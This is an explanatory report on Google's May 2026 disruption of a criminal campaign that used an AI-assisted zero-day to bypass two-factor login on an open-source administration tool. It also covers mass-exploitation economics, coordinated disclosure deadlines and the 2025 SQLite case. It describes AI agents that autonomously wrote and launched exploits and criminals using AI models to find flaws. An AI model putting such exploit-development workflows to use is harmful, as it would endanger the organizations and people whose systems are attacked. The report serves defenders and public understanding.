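# Google's disruption of a planned AI-enabled mass exploitation campaign, May 2026

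## What did Google say it stopped in May 2026?

On 11 May 2026 Google announced that it had disrupted a plan by criminal hackers to break into many computer systems at once. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prominent cybercriminals had worked together to attack a popular open-source program for administering computer systems through a web browser. They had written a script that got past the program's two-step login by exploiting a flaw unknown to its makers. Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped them find the flaw and develop a way to exploit it. Google alerted the program's maintainers, who fixed the flaw. It named neither the program nor the criminals.

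Google's own claim about the result is modest. It writes in its report's opening summary that its discovery "may have prevented" the use of the script, and later that it worked with the vendor to "disrupt this threat activity". Much of the press coverage was firmer. The Telegraph India's *Google says hackers used artificial intelligence to exploit software flaw* reports that the attack "was blocked". In the Associated Press story *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*, O'Brien (2026) writes that Google said it disrupted the operation before it caused any damage. These claims differ, because Google could have disrupted the criminals' plan after a few early break-ins, or when the plan had little chance of working anyway.

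### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do something the software should prevent. For example, an online shop might give each order its own page, with the order number in the web address. If the shop doesn't check who is requesting the page, that missing check is a vulnerability, because a customer can change the number by one and read a stranger's name and address.

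An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. For the shop, it could be a ten-line script that counts upward through the order numbers and saves every page. A patch is a change to the software that fixes the vulnerability, but it protects a shop only after someone installs it. Here, the patch could check that the person logged in is the owner of the order.

The flaw is a zero-day as long as the makers of the shop software do not know about the missing check. O'Brien explains that the name refers to the zero days engineers have had to develop a fix. Security people use the word loosely for both the flaw and the exploit built on it, as Google does in its account of the May case. Once the makers have announced or fixed the flaw, it becomes an n-day. It stays open on every installation that lacks the update, and anyone who reads the announcement can now look for the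 flaw.

Attackers have begun to automate turning patches into n-day exploits. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that Google's analysts found on a server exposed on the internet. The agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch. They looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it, with no human involved. The criminals in the May case had a more valuable exploit, for a flaw that had no patch.

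Zero-day attacks are still uncommon. Google's analysts counted an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month from January through August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). They recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities of all kinds in those eight months. In that time, the number of vulnerabilities published each month doubled to 10,740. The analysts saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of those published in 2026. Zero-days used to be so scarce that one could sell for millions of dollars on the black market, according to The New York Times' *Google Says Criminal Hackers Used A.I. to Find a Major Software Flaw* (2026).

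Two-factor authentication (2FA) is a login check that requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code that a bank texts to a customer's phone. A thief who has only the password can't log in. With the flaw in the May case, the criminals could skip the second check, but they still needed a valid username and password.

Mass exploitation means using one exploit against as many exposed installations as possible in a short time. A criminal who held the script for the shop software would run it against every shop using that software over a single weekend. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, explains that extortionists have to make themselves known to their victims, which makes it hard to keep using a zero-day for long, so their best option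 is to use it fast. Government spies have less to gain from speed and, as Hultquist told O'Brien, typically work slowly and quietly.

The program in the May case (from here on, the affected tool) is a web-based system administration tool. The Spokesman-Review's *Hackers used AI to build zero-day attack, Google researchers say* explains that businesses use such tools to remotely configure servers, websites and applications, including security settings and employees' accounts and permissions. Because the affected tool is open-source, an attacker can search its code for flaws without accessing anyone's server, whether or not they use an AI model.

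### GTIG and the May report

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks government-backed hackers, zero-day exploits, influence campaigns and serious cybercrime. It describes its task as countering threats to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and to Google's users and customers. The affected tool is not a Google product, so GTIG could not fix it and had to go through the vendor.

GTIG combines Google's own Threat Analysis Group with Mandiant, an incident-response firm that organizations hire to investigate break-ins. Google completed its purchase of Mandiant in September 2022 (Jacob, *Google Completes Acquisition of Mandiant*, 2022), and the firm joined Google Cloud and kept its name. The two teams kept using different names for the same hackers for years. GTIG began to replace these with a single naming system only in July 2026 (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Updated Cyber Threat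 Actor Naming System*, 2026).

GTIG's link to Mandiant gives it a view from inside victims' networks. GTIG based its 11 May publication (the "May report") on Mandiant's investigations, on Gemini (Google's own AI model) and on its own research. It has not disclosed which of these led it to the exploit. Gemini seems the least likely source because Google does not believe that the criminals used it, but that is an inference.

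The only first-hand account of the case comes from Google, which also sells threat intelligence and profits from a reputation for catching hackers. The web page for its May report has an invitation to book a demonstration at the top.

The May report belongs to a series on how hackers use AI. It followed an edition in February 2026, and GTIG published another *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* on 8 September. The May report covers the zero-day case in only a few paragraphs, with a picture of the criminals' code and a chart comparing AI models with older methods of finding flaws. The rest describes Chinese and North Korean groups that used AI to hunt for vulnerabilities, malware with AI-written decoy code, an Android backdoor steered by Gemini, AI-made propaganda, bulk trade in access to AI models, and attacks on the software that connects those models to other systems.

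GTIG put the case first in its summary because it had never before identified a hacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The claim covers only what GTIG has seen. Other hackers may well have done the same earlier without anyone noticing, and CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* calls this probable.

The May report's claim that the criminals used AI rests on one sentence, and the wording of that sentence varies between sources. The New York Times and Mint's *Google intercepts a massive cyberattack powered by first-ever AI-generated zero-day exploit* both quote GTIG as having high confidence that the criminals "likely leveraged" an AI model. A later copy of the web page has only "leveraged", a small change that removes the hedge. Either Google edited the page after publication or the two outlets worked from an earlier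 draft.

GTIG is also inconsistent about how many people were involved. Its summary mentions one "criminal threat actor" (a term for any person or group behind an attack), while the body of the report describes several actors "partnering". CyberScoop describes a single well-known group. Most of these descriptions would fit either one group with several members or several allied groups.

### The chronology, as far as it is public

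The only exact date Google has given is the date of publication. The New York Times says only that Google found the exploit "within the past few months". The Spokesman-Review reports that Google called the discovery "recent" but would not say when it happened.

Google then notified the vendor and, according to O'Brien, law enforcement. CyberScoop reports that the warning reached the vendor before the criminals began their campaign. The New York Times adds that it came early enough for a patch before the attack could do damage. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) gives a slightly different order of events, in which the attempt was thwarted and Google "has since disclosed" the flaw to the vendor. This may just be loose phrasing in a short news item. The patch existed by 11 May, when SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit*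 (2026) mentioned it.

Google prepared the announcement with some care. The Hacker News' *Hackers Used AI to Develop First Known Zero-Day 2FA Bypass* (2026) quotes a report "shared with" the outlet, apparently ahead of time, and SiliconANGLE's full write-up is time-stamped 9 a.m. US Eastern time on the day of the announcement. Hultquist gave interviews to several newsrooms. At least one outsider, Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, saw the findings before their release. He told The New York Times that the signs of AI authorship were compelling. His published remarks address who or what wrote the code, but not whether Google stopped an attack.

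Governments and companies were already worried about AI and hacking when the news came. In April the AI company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered so capable at hacking that it gave access only to a small group of trusted organizations. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, some decades old, in every major operating system and web browser. Google does not think the criminals used Mythos. It has not said when it made its discovery, so they may have built their exploit before Anthropic announced the model.

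Several other dates are missing:

- when the criminals found the flaw
- when GTIG came across the exploit
- when Google told the vendor
- when the vendor released the patch
- when the criminals meant to strike, if they had settled on a day

Without the dates of GTIG's discovery and of the patch, outsiders can't calculate how long users of the affected tool remained exposed while Google knew of the danger. The patch date would also show how long administrators had to install the update before the May report disclosed that such a flaw had existed. Without the planned date of the attack, outsiders can't tell whether Google acted hours or months before the criminals intended to strike.

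## What was the planned attack, and how much harm could it have done?

The criminals planned to run their script against many installations of the affected tool in a single operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group has not published how many installations the criminals planned to target or what they intended to do once inside. Any estimate of the harm therefore has to be based on how such campaigns usually run, and it has to be limited by the fact that the exploit only worked with a valid password.

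### How a mass exploitation campaign runs

A mass exploitation campaign begins with a flaw in a program that many organizations connect to the internet. The criminals find the flaw themselves or buy it from someone else. Then they list the exposed installations, which is not hard, because some search engines catalog internet-connected machines the way Google catalogs web pages. The security company Rapid7 searched one of these engines, Shodan, for a web hosting program called cPanel and got about 1.5 million results.

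The criminals then automate the break-in so that they can repeat it quickly. They often leave a hidden way back into each machine, which a later patch does not remove. *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes how this worked in attacks on MOVEit, a program for sending large files. The criminals installed a small program on each server that could copy files and create a new administrator account called "Health Check Service". If the victim rebuilt the web server but kept the old database, the account remained.

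Criminals make their money in the last stage of an attack. Some install ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files, and charge for the key. Others copy the files and threaten to publish them. Cl0p, the extortion group behind the MOVEit attacks, has mostly preferred theft since 2021, according to the FBI and CISA. The likely reason, according to Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, is that a group that only copies files can attack more victims before a patch arrives.

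Ransom demands can come weeks after the theft. In early 2023 Cl0p attacked GoAnywhere, another file-transfer program, and claimed to have taken data from about 130 victims in 10 days. It then spent several weeks going through the files before writing to the victims' executives.

### Why an administration tool is worth attacking

Cl0p usually targets programs that store sensitive data. *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign* (Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues, 2025) points out that this spares the criminals from having to move through the victim's network to find something worth stealing. A web administration tool may hold little of value itself, but it is attractive because it controls the servers behind it. Someone who logs in with full rights can read the databases, alter the websites, add accounts and install software, including ransomware.

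A recent attack on cPanel gives an idea of the scale. cPanel is not the affected tool but does a similar job, though attackers needed no password to exploit its flaw. Rapid7 writes that a successful attacker gains control of the host system, its databases and the websites it manages. Cybersecurity Dive reports that cPanel and its companion program manage more than 70 million domains, and Rapid7 counted 1.5 million installations, which works out to about 47 domains per installation. This average is rough because the two counts come from different sources and Rapid7 calls its own query naive. Still, one break-in at a hosting company can expose dozens of its customers.

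Hackers were exploiting the cPanel flaw by 23 February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *cPanel zero-day exploited for months before patch release (CVE-2026-41940)*. cPanel disclosed it on 28 April, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical cPanel & WHM Vulnerability Exploited as Zero-Day for Months*, so attackers had at least nine weeks to use it before disclosure. Daily Security Review's *One Zero-Day, 40,000 Servers* reports that more than 40,000 servers were compromised, roughly 3% of the installations Rapid7 counted. It dates all of those break-ins to before the disclosure, which is doubtful because other reports describe widespread exploitation afterwards. If the total is even roughly right, attackers compromised only a small share of the exposed servers, even though the flaw required no password.

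### The flaw and the passwords

The May report traces the flaw to a "hardcoded trust assumption". The developer had written a fixed exception into the program that made it trust a user without requiring the second proof. In a hypothetical case, a program might skip the phone code for anyone who appears to be on the office network, without checking that they are. Google has not described the actual exception.

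Because this kind of mistake is in the program's logic, exploiting it should work in much the same way on every installation that runs the same version with 2FA turned on, which matters for a large-scale attack. Exploits that corrupt a computer's memory are often less dependable and can crash one machine after succeeding on another.

The need for a password limited the harm the exploit could do. It helped the criminals only at installations that used 2FA and for which they already had a valid login, since without 2FA the password alone was enough to get in. Even then, an intruder would presumably get only the rights of the account they logged in to, which might belong to an administrator or a junior employee.

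Criminals can get passwords by tricking people into typing them into a fake login page, trying passwords leaked from other sites, or buying them. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers, and sellers offer the resulting logs on underground forums. Ukhanov and colleagues think that such logs supplied the logins for hundreds, perhaps thousands, of hijacked email accounts that extortionists used to write to their victims in 2025. Other sellers, known as access brokers, sell existing access to company networks. The FBI and CISA describe the criminals behind Cl0p as both buyers and sellers of such access.

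Some groups also share what they steal. The May report describes TeamPCP, which hid password-stealing code in popular software packages in early 2026. The stolen data included keys to cloud services, which TeamPCP made money from by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups.

None of this shows that the criminals in the May case had passwords for the affected tool. They probably had some or expected to get them, since a way around 2FA is of little use without a password. Google has not said how many they had.

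### An invented example

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that 100,000 installations of the tool are open to the internet, and that the criminals have working stolen passwords for 2% of them, or 2,000. If half of those 2,000 use 2FA, the criminals can get into 1,000 installations with passwords alone and all 2,000 with the exploit.

Suppose N installations are exposed, a share p of them have a working stolen password, and a share f of those use 2FA. Passwords alone then give access to N × p × (1 − f) installations. The exploit raises that to N × p, an increase of N × p × f. The table varies one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed.

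| Assumption | Reachable with passwords alone | Reachable with the exploit | Added by the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 installations | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 million installations | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Passwords for 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Passwords for 10% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 2FA on 10% of those | 1,800 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2FA on 90% of those | 200 | 2,000 | 1,800 |

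Every column scales in proportion to the number of installations and the share of stolen passwords. The use of 2FA changes only how much of the total is due to the exploit, which adds little if hardly anyone has turned 2FA on but multiplies the criminals' reach by ten if nearly everyone has. In every row, the criminals can still get into the installations in the first column of numbers after a patch, because the passwords still work there.

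The example probably overstates the criminals' potential gain in one respect. Administrators who turn on 2FA are likely to be more careful with their passwords too, so 2FA may be rarer among installations with stolen passwords than among the tool's users in general, which would make the figures in the last column smaller.

The attackers would also break into fewer machines than they could reach, because some owners would notice the intrusion, others would patch in time, and the script might fail on some machines.

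### Two campaigns that needed no password

If the flaw had let anyone in without a login, attackers could have reached all 100,000 installations in the example, fifty times as many. Two of the best-documented mass exploitation campaigns of recent years used flaws like that.

The first was Cl0p's attack on MOVEit. An "unauthenticated attacker" could exploit the flaw, according to *CVE-2023-34362* (2023), its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Cl0p began exploiting it on 27 May 2023 and was already taking data from MOVEit servers before the maker, Progress Software, issued a patch on 31 May. The security company Emsisoft puts the number of MOVEit installations that lost data in the hundreds, but by 28 June 2024 it had counted 2,773 affected organizations and 95,788,491 affected people.

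Attacks on hundreds of servers affected thousands of organizations mostly because many organizations shared suppliers. An organization could lose data because its vendor used a contractor whose subcontractor used MOVEit. The government contractor Maximus alone accounted for 11.3 million of the people affected. Emsisoft warns that its total counts some people more than once because several organizations that held their data were hit.

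Emsisoft also gives a cost of about $15.8 billion, which it calculated by multiplying the number of people by $165, IBM's estimate of the average cost of each record lost in a data breach. Emsisoft makes clear that this figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured losses of that size.

The second campaign hit Oracle E-Business Suite, which large organizations use to run their finances, purchasing and staff records. Ukhanov and colleagues report that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the software by 9 August 2025, with suspicious activity from 10 July. Extortion emails sent under the Cl0p name began on 29 September. On 4 October, eight weeks after the first known exploitation, Oracle released an emergency patch and warned that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without a username or password. It released another emergency patch on 11 October.

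Early counts of the victims varied within Google. On 9 October, Hultquist spoke of "dozens of organizations" in a statement to The Hacker News (2025). The same day, Reuters' *Google says 'likely over 100' affected by Oracle-linked hacking campaign* (2025) reported a higher estimate from the company. By March 2026, the criminals had listed more than 100 alleged victims on their website, according to SecurityWeek's *Oracle EBS Hack*. They had published links to stolen files for most of them, a sign that those victims had not paid. The list is an imperfect measure because extortion groups exaggerate, as SecurityWeek notes, and a victim who pays early may never appear on it.

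A campaign that hits relatively few organizations can still affect millions of people. SecurityWeek's *3.5 Million Affected by University of Phoenix Data Breach* reports that the criminals took data on nearly 3.5 million people from that one university between 13 and 22 August 2025. The data included Social Security numbers and bank account numbers. The university learned of the theft on 21 November, the day after the criminals named it as a victim.

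These campaigns often seem to hit about a hundred organizations directly. Cl0p claimed about 130 victims for GoAnywhere, and the Oracle E-Business Suite list has a little over 100. UT Austin RSOC's *ShinyHunters targets Oracle PeopleSoft at 100-plus universities and colleges* (2026) describes a similar claim by another extortion group in June 2026. These numbers come mostly from the criminals, who have reason to inflate them.

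The group in the May case may have been capable of something similar, since Hultquist told CyberScoop that it had a "strong record" of mass exploitation. But its exploit was more limited than those Cl0p used against MOVEit and Oracle, because it worked only where the group already had a login, whereas Cl0p could try every exposed server it found.

### What AI's speed adds

Hultquist argues that criminals are among those with the most to gain from AI, because it lets them find and weaponize flaws faster. He told O'Brien that defenders are in a race to stop intruders before they can take enough data for extortion or launch ransomware, and that AI will be a "huge advantage" to the intruders because they can move much faster.

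The argument is strongest for n-days. Once a patch is public, users have only until attackers work out the flaw to install it, so faster attackers leave them less time. The effect is less direct for a zero-day, because the time the criminals spent finding the flaw doesn't change how quickly anyone notices the first break-in. Google's evidence of AI use in the May case concerns finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Nothing public suggests that the criminals planned to use AI to carry out the break-ins or to sort through stolen files, which took Cl0p weeks after the GoAnywhere attack.

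Faster research could still do harm by making zero-days cheaper. In the email Reuters quoted, Google judged that the Oracle attackers had probably put significant resources into research before the attack. If an AI model can do much of that work, groups with less money can run such campaigns, and well-funded groups can run them more often. Ryan Dewhurst, head of threat intelligence at the security company watchTowr, told The Hacker News that AI already reduces the effort needed to find and weaponize flaws. He added that the time between discovery and attack had been shrinking for years, so AI is speeding up an existing trend.

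The Oracle campaign also suggests that criminals do not always have to hurry. They worked quietly for about seven weeks before sending the first extortion emails. Ukhanov and colleagues conclude that the delay almost certainly increased the damage, because the criminals could keep robbing organizations without alerting anyone. Hultquist's point about extortion still holds once the criminals contact the first victim, because others can then look for the flaw. Before that, waiting can be more profitable than acting quickly. Google has called the May case a planned mass exploitation operation but has not said which approach the criminals intended to take.

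### The range of possible harm

At the low end, the attack might have harmed almost nobody. The criminals may have had few working passwords, few of the installations those passwords opened may have used 2FA, or the script may have failed in practice. The public facts don't rule out any of these.

The high end depends mainly on how many working passwords the criminals had. For the exploit to add 100 installations, about as many as there are organizations on the Oracle list, they would have needed logins for 200, if half of those used 2FA. The Oracle campaign involved hundreds or thousands of hijacked email accounts, but email logins are much easier to get than logins for one particular administration tool. Adding 1,000 installations would have taken 2,000 logins, and nothing in the public record suggests the criminals had enough passwords to add tens of thousands.

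A reasonable estimate is therefore between zero and the low thousands of installations, probably toward the lower end. This is a judgment based on comparable cases, and a very widely used tool or a very large collection of passwords would raise the upper limit.

The number of people the attack could have affected is harder to estimate. A hundred servers that each run one small company's website would mean a hundred victims and perhaps a few thousand customers. A hundred servers at hosting companies would carry about 4,700 domains, based on cPanel's rough average. A single server holding a large university's records could expose millions of people. To narrow the range, outsiders would need to know how many installations were exposed, how many logins the criminals held and what kind of organizations use the tool.

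## How did Google and the vendor block the campaign?

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes the response in one sentence of the May report, saying it worked with the vendor to "responsibly disclose" the flaw and disrupt the criminals' activity. Press reports also mention a notice to law enforcement and a patch. The rest of the response probably followed security researchers' usual practice.

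### The response, step by step

GTIG first obtained the criminals' code. It analyzed several exploits from the planned campaign and found the zero-day in one of them, a Python script. Google has not said where it got the code, but investigators sometimes find exploits on servers that criminals have left open to the internet, on earlier victims' computers, or in private chat groups the investigators have joined. Public information doesn't indicate which of these is more likely.

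GTIG then had to establish that the flaw was new, because criminals also use many n-day exploits, which target known flaws. An analyst would normally compare what the script does with public catalogs of known flaws, then run it against a fully updated copy of the tool on an isolated machine. If the script still works, no released fix stops it. Since the affected tool is open-source, GTIG could install a copy without asking anyone. Its analysts evidently also read the tool's code, because they traced the flaw to the developer's hard-coded exception.

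GTIG then reported the flaw to the vendor. Project Zero, Google's best-known team for finding security flaws, sends vendors a detailed technical description and often suggests a code change (Google Project Zero, 2019). GTIG probably did something similar. It also had the criminals' script, so it could have shown the vendor a working attack, which would have saved time confirming the flaw.

Only O'Brien reports that Google also notified law enforcement. In the May report, GTIG mentions working with law enforcement only in a general passage about abuse of Google's services. Google has not said which agency it notified, or whether it did so before or after contacting the vendor.

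The evidence for the patch also comes from the press, since GTIG describes the disclosure and disruption but doesn't mention a fix. CyberScoop reports that the flaw has been patched, and The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* adds that Google worked with the vendor on the patch, which could mean anything from writing the code to answering a few questions.

### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

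Google uses the term "responsible disclosure" for what is more widely known as coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software maker privately and keeps it secret until a fix is ready, so that attackers do not learn of it while users have no defense. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and the Japanese, Dutch and British cybersecurity agencies, advises software makers to publish instructions for reporting flaws. It also recommends procedures for sorting the reports, fixing the flaws and assigning CVE identifiers, the public catalog numbers that identify individual flaws.

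The arrangement works badly if the maker is slow. Google's researchers let makers set the schedule for more than a decade. According to Google Project Zero, many fixes took over six months and some never came, while evidence grew that attackers were finding many of the same flaws. Project Zero now gives a maker 90 days and then publishes the details, whether or not a patch exists. Its *90+30 policy* sets a much shorter limit for flaws that attackers are already using.

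| | Ordinary flaw | Flaw under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time to release a patch | 90 days | 7 days |
| Possible extension | 14 days | 3 days |
| Publication if the patch is on time | 30 days after the patch | 30 days after the patch |
| Publication if the patch comes during the extension | Day 120 | Day 37 |
| Publication if there is no patch | Day 90 | Day 7 |

If a vendor patches an ordinary flaw on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77, which gives users 30 days to install the update. Vendors usually meet the deadline. Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws from February 2015, when it introduced the extension, to July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the extension.

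Google introduced the seven-day limit in 2013. Dark Reading's *Google Sets New 'Aggressive' 7-Day Deadline For Vendors* quotes its researchers, who argued that attackers compromise more computers each day such a flaw stays secret and unpatched. Once attackers know about a flaw, secrecy no longer protects users, and a public warning at least lets administrators disconnect the program or restrict who can reach it.

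Google has extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. Four of those 10 involved flaws under attack. One of the four took 23 days, and the other three took between 98 and 101.

The seven-day limit comes from a company-wide Google policy, so it presumably applies to GTIG as well as to Project Zero. But it covers flaws that attackers are "actively" exploiting against real users, and by Google's account the criminals in the May case had only planned to do so. Read literally, the policy gave the vendor 90 days. However, Mandiant also reports flaws itself. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* credits one Mandiant tool with flaws that received 12 CVE identifiers, with another dozen still going through disclosure. If Mandiant's investigators found the criminals' exploit, they may have reported it on Mandiant's own terms.

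A planned attack doesn't fit either category well. The criminals could have attacked any day, which was a reason to hurry, but an early public warning might have prompted them to attack before the vendor had a fix. GTIG therefore had good reason to keep quiet until the fix was ready. It has not disclosed what deadline it set, if any.

Like Google, other organizations mostly shorten their disclosure deadlines only when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The security company VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* cuts the deadline from 120 days to 7 when the company finds such exploitation. Rapid7's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* is stricter and calls for publication about 72 hours after discovery, even if no update exists. One exception is the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings on to vendors. Its *Disclosure Policy* normally gives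 vendors 120 days, but only 30 for a critical flaw that a faulty patch left open, if exploitation is "detected or imminent". The word "imminent" would cover a planned attack like the one in the May case, but the clause applies only to failed patches.

### What a patch can block

A patch protects only the installations whose administrators install it before the attack. In the invented example, the exploit added 1,000 installations to the criminals' reach. If u is the share patched in time, the exploit adds N × p × f × (1 − u) installations, which is 400 when 60% are patched and 100 when 90% are. If the criminals attack on the day the patch comes out, nearly all 1,000 are still exposed.

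Vendors often have no such head start. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) gives Mandiant's figure for the mean time from patch to first exploitation as minus seven days, so attackers begin on average a week before a patch exists. In the May case, if Google's account is right, the patch came first and administrators had at least some chance to update.

Blocking a campaign this way is harder when the software is open source, partly because many projects have only a few volunteer maintainers, who may have to handle an urgent report in their spare time. To account for this, Anthropic's disclosure policy is to try to agree on a pace that maintainers can sustain before sending them a large number of findings, except for flaws under attack, and to include a draft patch where it can. The fix in the May case may have been short, since the vendor mainly had to remove or narrow one exception.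 But another part of the program may have relied on that exception, and Google Project Zero notes that first patches have sometimes been incomplete or introduced a new flaw.

An open-source project publishes its code changes, whereas a commercial vendor can ship a finished program and keep its source code private. Anyone can read an open-source fix, including attackers who compare the old and new versions. Google Project Zero therefore regards a public code change as roughly equal to disclosing the vulnerability, even if the change isn't labeled as a security fix. Some projects publish a fix as soon as it is ready, while others try to coordinate its release. A delay between the code change and the installable update would give attackers a head start.

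Finally, the maintainers usually don't know who their users are. People can download the program without registering, and many get it from others who have repackaged it. An open-source project therefore can't email every user about an urgent update, as a company with paying customers can. It has to rely on public notices, automatic updates and the people who repackage its work. SecurityWeek describes a Project Zero trial meant to shorten this last delay, in which the team names an affected product within a week of reporting a flaw.

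### Other ways to disrupt an attack

Security companies use the word "disrupt" for many kinds of action. Police can arrest the criminals or seize the servers they use. Hosting companies and AI developers can close the criminals' accounts. Investigators can warn the criminals' chosen targets, and organizations whose passwords the criminals hold, to change passwords and watch for break-ins.

The choice of measure affects what the criminals can do next. Criminals who lose a server can rent another and reuse the same exploit. A patch blocks the exploit, but the criminals keep their servers and stolen passwords. Only arrests are likely to stop the same people from planning another campaign, and only if police catch enough of them.

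Google has taken some of these steps in other cases. In the May report, GTIG writes that Google disabled the "assets" behind PROMPTSPY, the Android backdoor steered by Gemini, and closes misused Gemini accounts. ChannelLife Australia describes an earlier case in which an Iranian group, MUDDYCOAST, while using Gemini, exposed the web domain from which it controlled its attacks. Google used this mistake to disrupt the group's campaign.

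On the public record, Google disrupted the campaign by reporting the flaw to the vendor, which then patched it. Google did not report closing any Gemini accounts, and doing so would probably not have helped, because it does not believe that the criminals used Gemini. Nor has it said that it warned the intended victims or the company behind the AI model the criminals did use. The notice to law enforcement may have started an investigation, but neither Google nor O'Brien mentions seized servers or arrests.

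### The SQLite case of 2025

Google had described a similar success ten months earlier. Google DeepMind and Project Zero had developed an AI agent called Big Sleep to search software for unknown flaws. On 15 July 2025, Google's president of global affairs announced in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, an open-source database engine that developers build into their own programs. According to the announcement, only attackers had known about the flaw, and Google believed they were about to use it.

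GTIG started with less information than it had in the May case. A Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that GTIG had seen signs of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not immediately identify the flaw. GTIG passed its few clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Joyce (2025), who headed Google's threat intelligence work, explains that a person would otherwise have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand. Google would not tell The Record who the attackers were or what the clues were.

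The flaw was in how SQLite numbered the columns used in a query that combines many rows into one result, such as a total. According to Google's technical advisory, reproduced in *SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025), SQLite shortened each column's number from 32 bits to 16. A signed 16-bit number can't go higher than 32,767, so the next column got the number −32,768. SQLite then used the negative number to look up a place in memory, and could read and overwrite data unrelated to the query. Google warned that an attacker might be able to run their own code this way.

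SQLite's developers consider such flaws less serious. An attacker could exploit this one only by getting a program to run database commands of the attacker's choosing, and the developers say few programs allow that. In most cases, the attackers would have needed a second flaw to run those commands.

SQLite's developers fixed the flaw quickly, although the published dates conflict. Google's advisory dates the report to 28 June 2025 and the fix to 30 June. The developers say they fixed the flaw on 27 June, a day before Google says it reported it, and released the fix on 28 June. They usually fix bugs within hours of a report, so a delay of more than a few days is unlikely whichever dates are right.

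They also published the fix without drawing attention to it. The release notes from SQLite (2025) list it seventh of nine changes. The entry describes it as avoiding "downstream assertion faults" (internal errors) and does not mention security. Google made its announcement 17 days after the release and published its full advisory on 25 August, 56 days after the date it gives for the fix. That is longer than the 30 days in Project Zero's usual schedule, so the case doesn't show that GTIG follows that schedule to the day.

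Many users had to wait longer for the fix because they get SQLite as part of other software. The developers of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, opened a ticket for the flaw on 15 July and closed it on 1 October, 96 days after SQLite's developers had fixed their own code (Moroney, 2025, *CVE-2025-6965 sqlite*). The flaw's official catalog entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), was still being updated in October 2026 with information about older versions of Siemens industrial software that contain the flaw. A fix for a web administration tool probably reaches users sooner, since administrators install the tool as a standalone program.

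| | SQLite, 2025 | Affected tool, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What GTIG started with | A few clues that attackers were preparing a zero-day | The criminals' exploits |
| How Google identified the flaw | Big Sleep searched for it | GTIG analyzed the exploits |
| What attackers needed first | A way to run their own database commands | A valid username and password |
| Time from report to fix | Probably a few days at most | Not disclosed |
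| CVE identifier | CVE-2025-6965 | Not disclosed |

Outsiders can check more of the SQLite case because they can read the faulty code, the fix and the release notes. MITRE's entry for the flaw also includes a CISA assessment from April 2026, ten months after the fix, that lists demonstration code but no attacks. This fits Google's claim that nobody got to use the flaw, although the assessment would not list an attack that no one noticed. Only Google has provided evidence that attackers were about to use the flaw.

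The entry also credits the discovery differently than Google's publicity does. Walker writes that Big Sleep "discovered" the flaw, while MITRE lists the finder as Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The two descriptions are compatible if Stolyarov supplied the clues and directed the search, but MITRE's gives the human analyst a much larger role.

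The May report does not support The Next Web's claim that Big Sleep also found the flaw in the May 2026 case. GTIG writes that Big Sleep "assisted in finding" a flaw that attackers were about to use, but this comes in a closing passage about Google's work on AI that does not mention the administration tool. The wording closely follows Walker's description of the SQLite flaw. In its shorter announcement of the report, Google likewise names Big Sleep only as one of its general defenses.

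GTIG attributes the discovery to its analysis of the criminals' exploits. It had the script, so it had much less need for an agent to search for the flaw. Big Sleep seems unlikely to have helped in a way Google has not disclosed, because Google publicized the agent's role in the SQLite case within three weeks of the fix and would have had strong reason to do so again.

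## What did Google reveal and withhold about the attackers, the target and the AI?

Google described the kind of criminals involved, the kind of program they planned to attack and the signs that an AI model had helped them, but it did not name the criminals, the program or the model. Some of the details come from interviews rather than the May report, so the table gives a source for each.

| Question | What Google said, and where | What it withheld |
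|---|---|---|
| Who planned the attack? | The May report: "prominent" criminals "partnering". CyberScoop, quoting Hultquist: a "strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". O'Brien: no evidence of ties to a hostile government | Names, aliases, number of groups |
| What program did they target? | The May report: a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering systems | Product, vendor, affected versions |
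| What was the flaw? | The May report: a hard-coded exception that let a user with a valid password skip 2FA | CVE identifier, official severity score, the faulty code |
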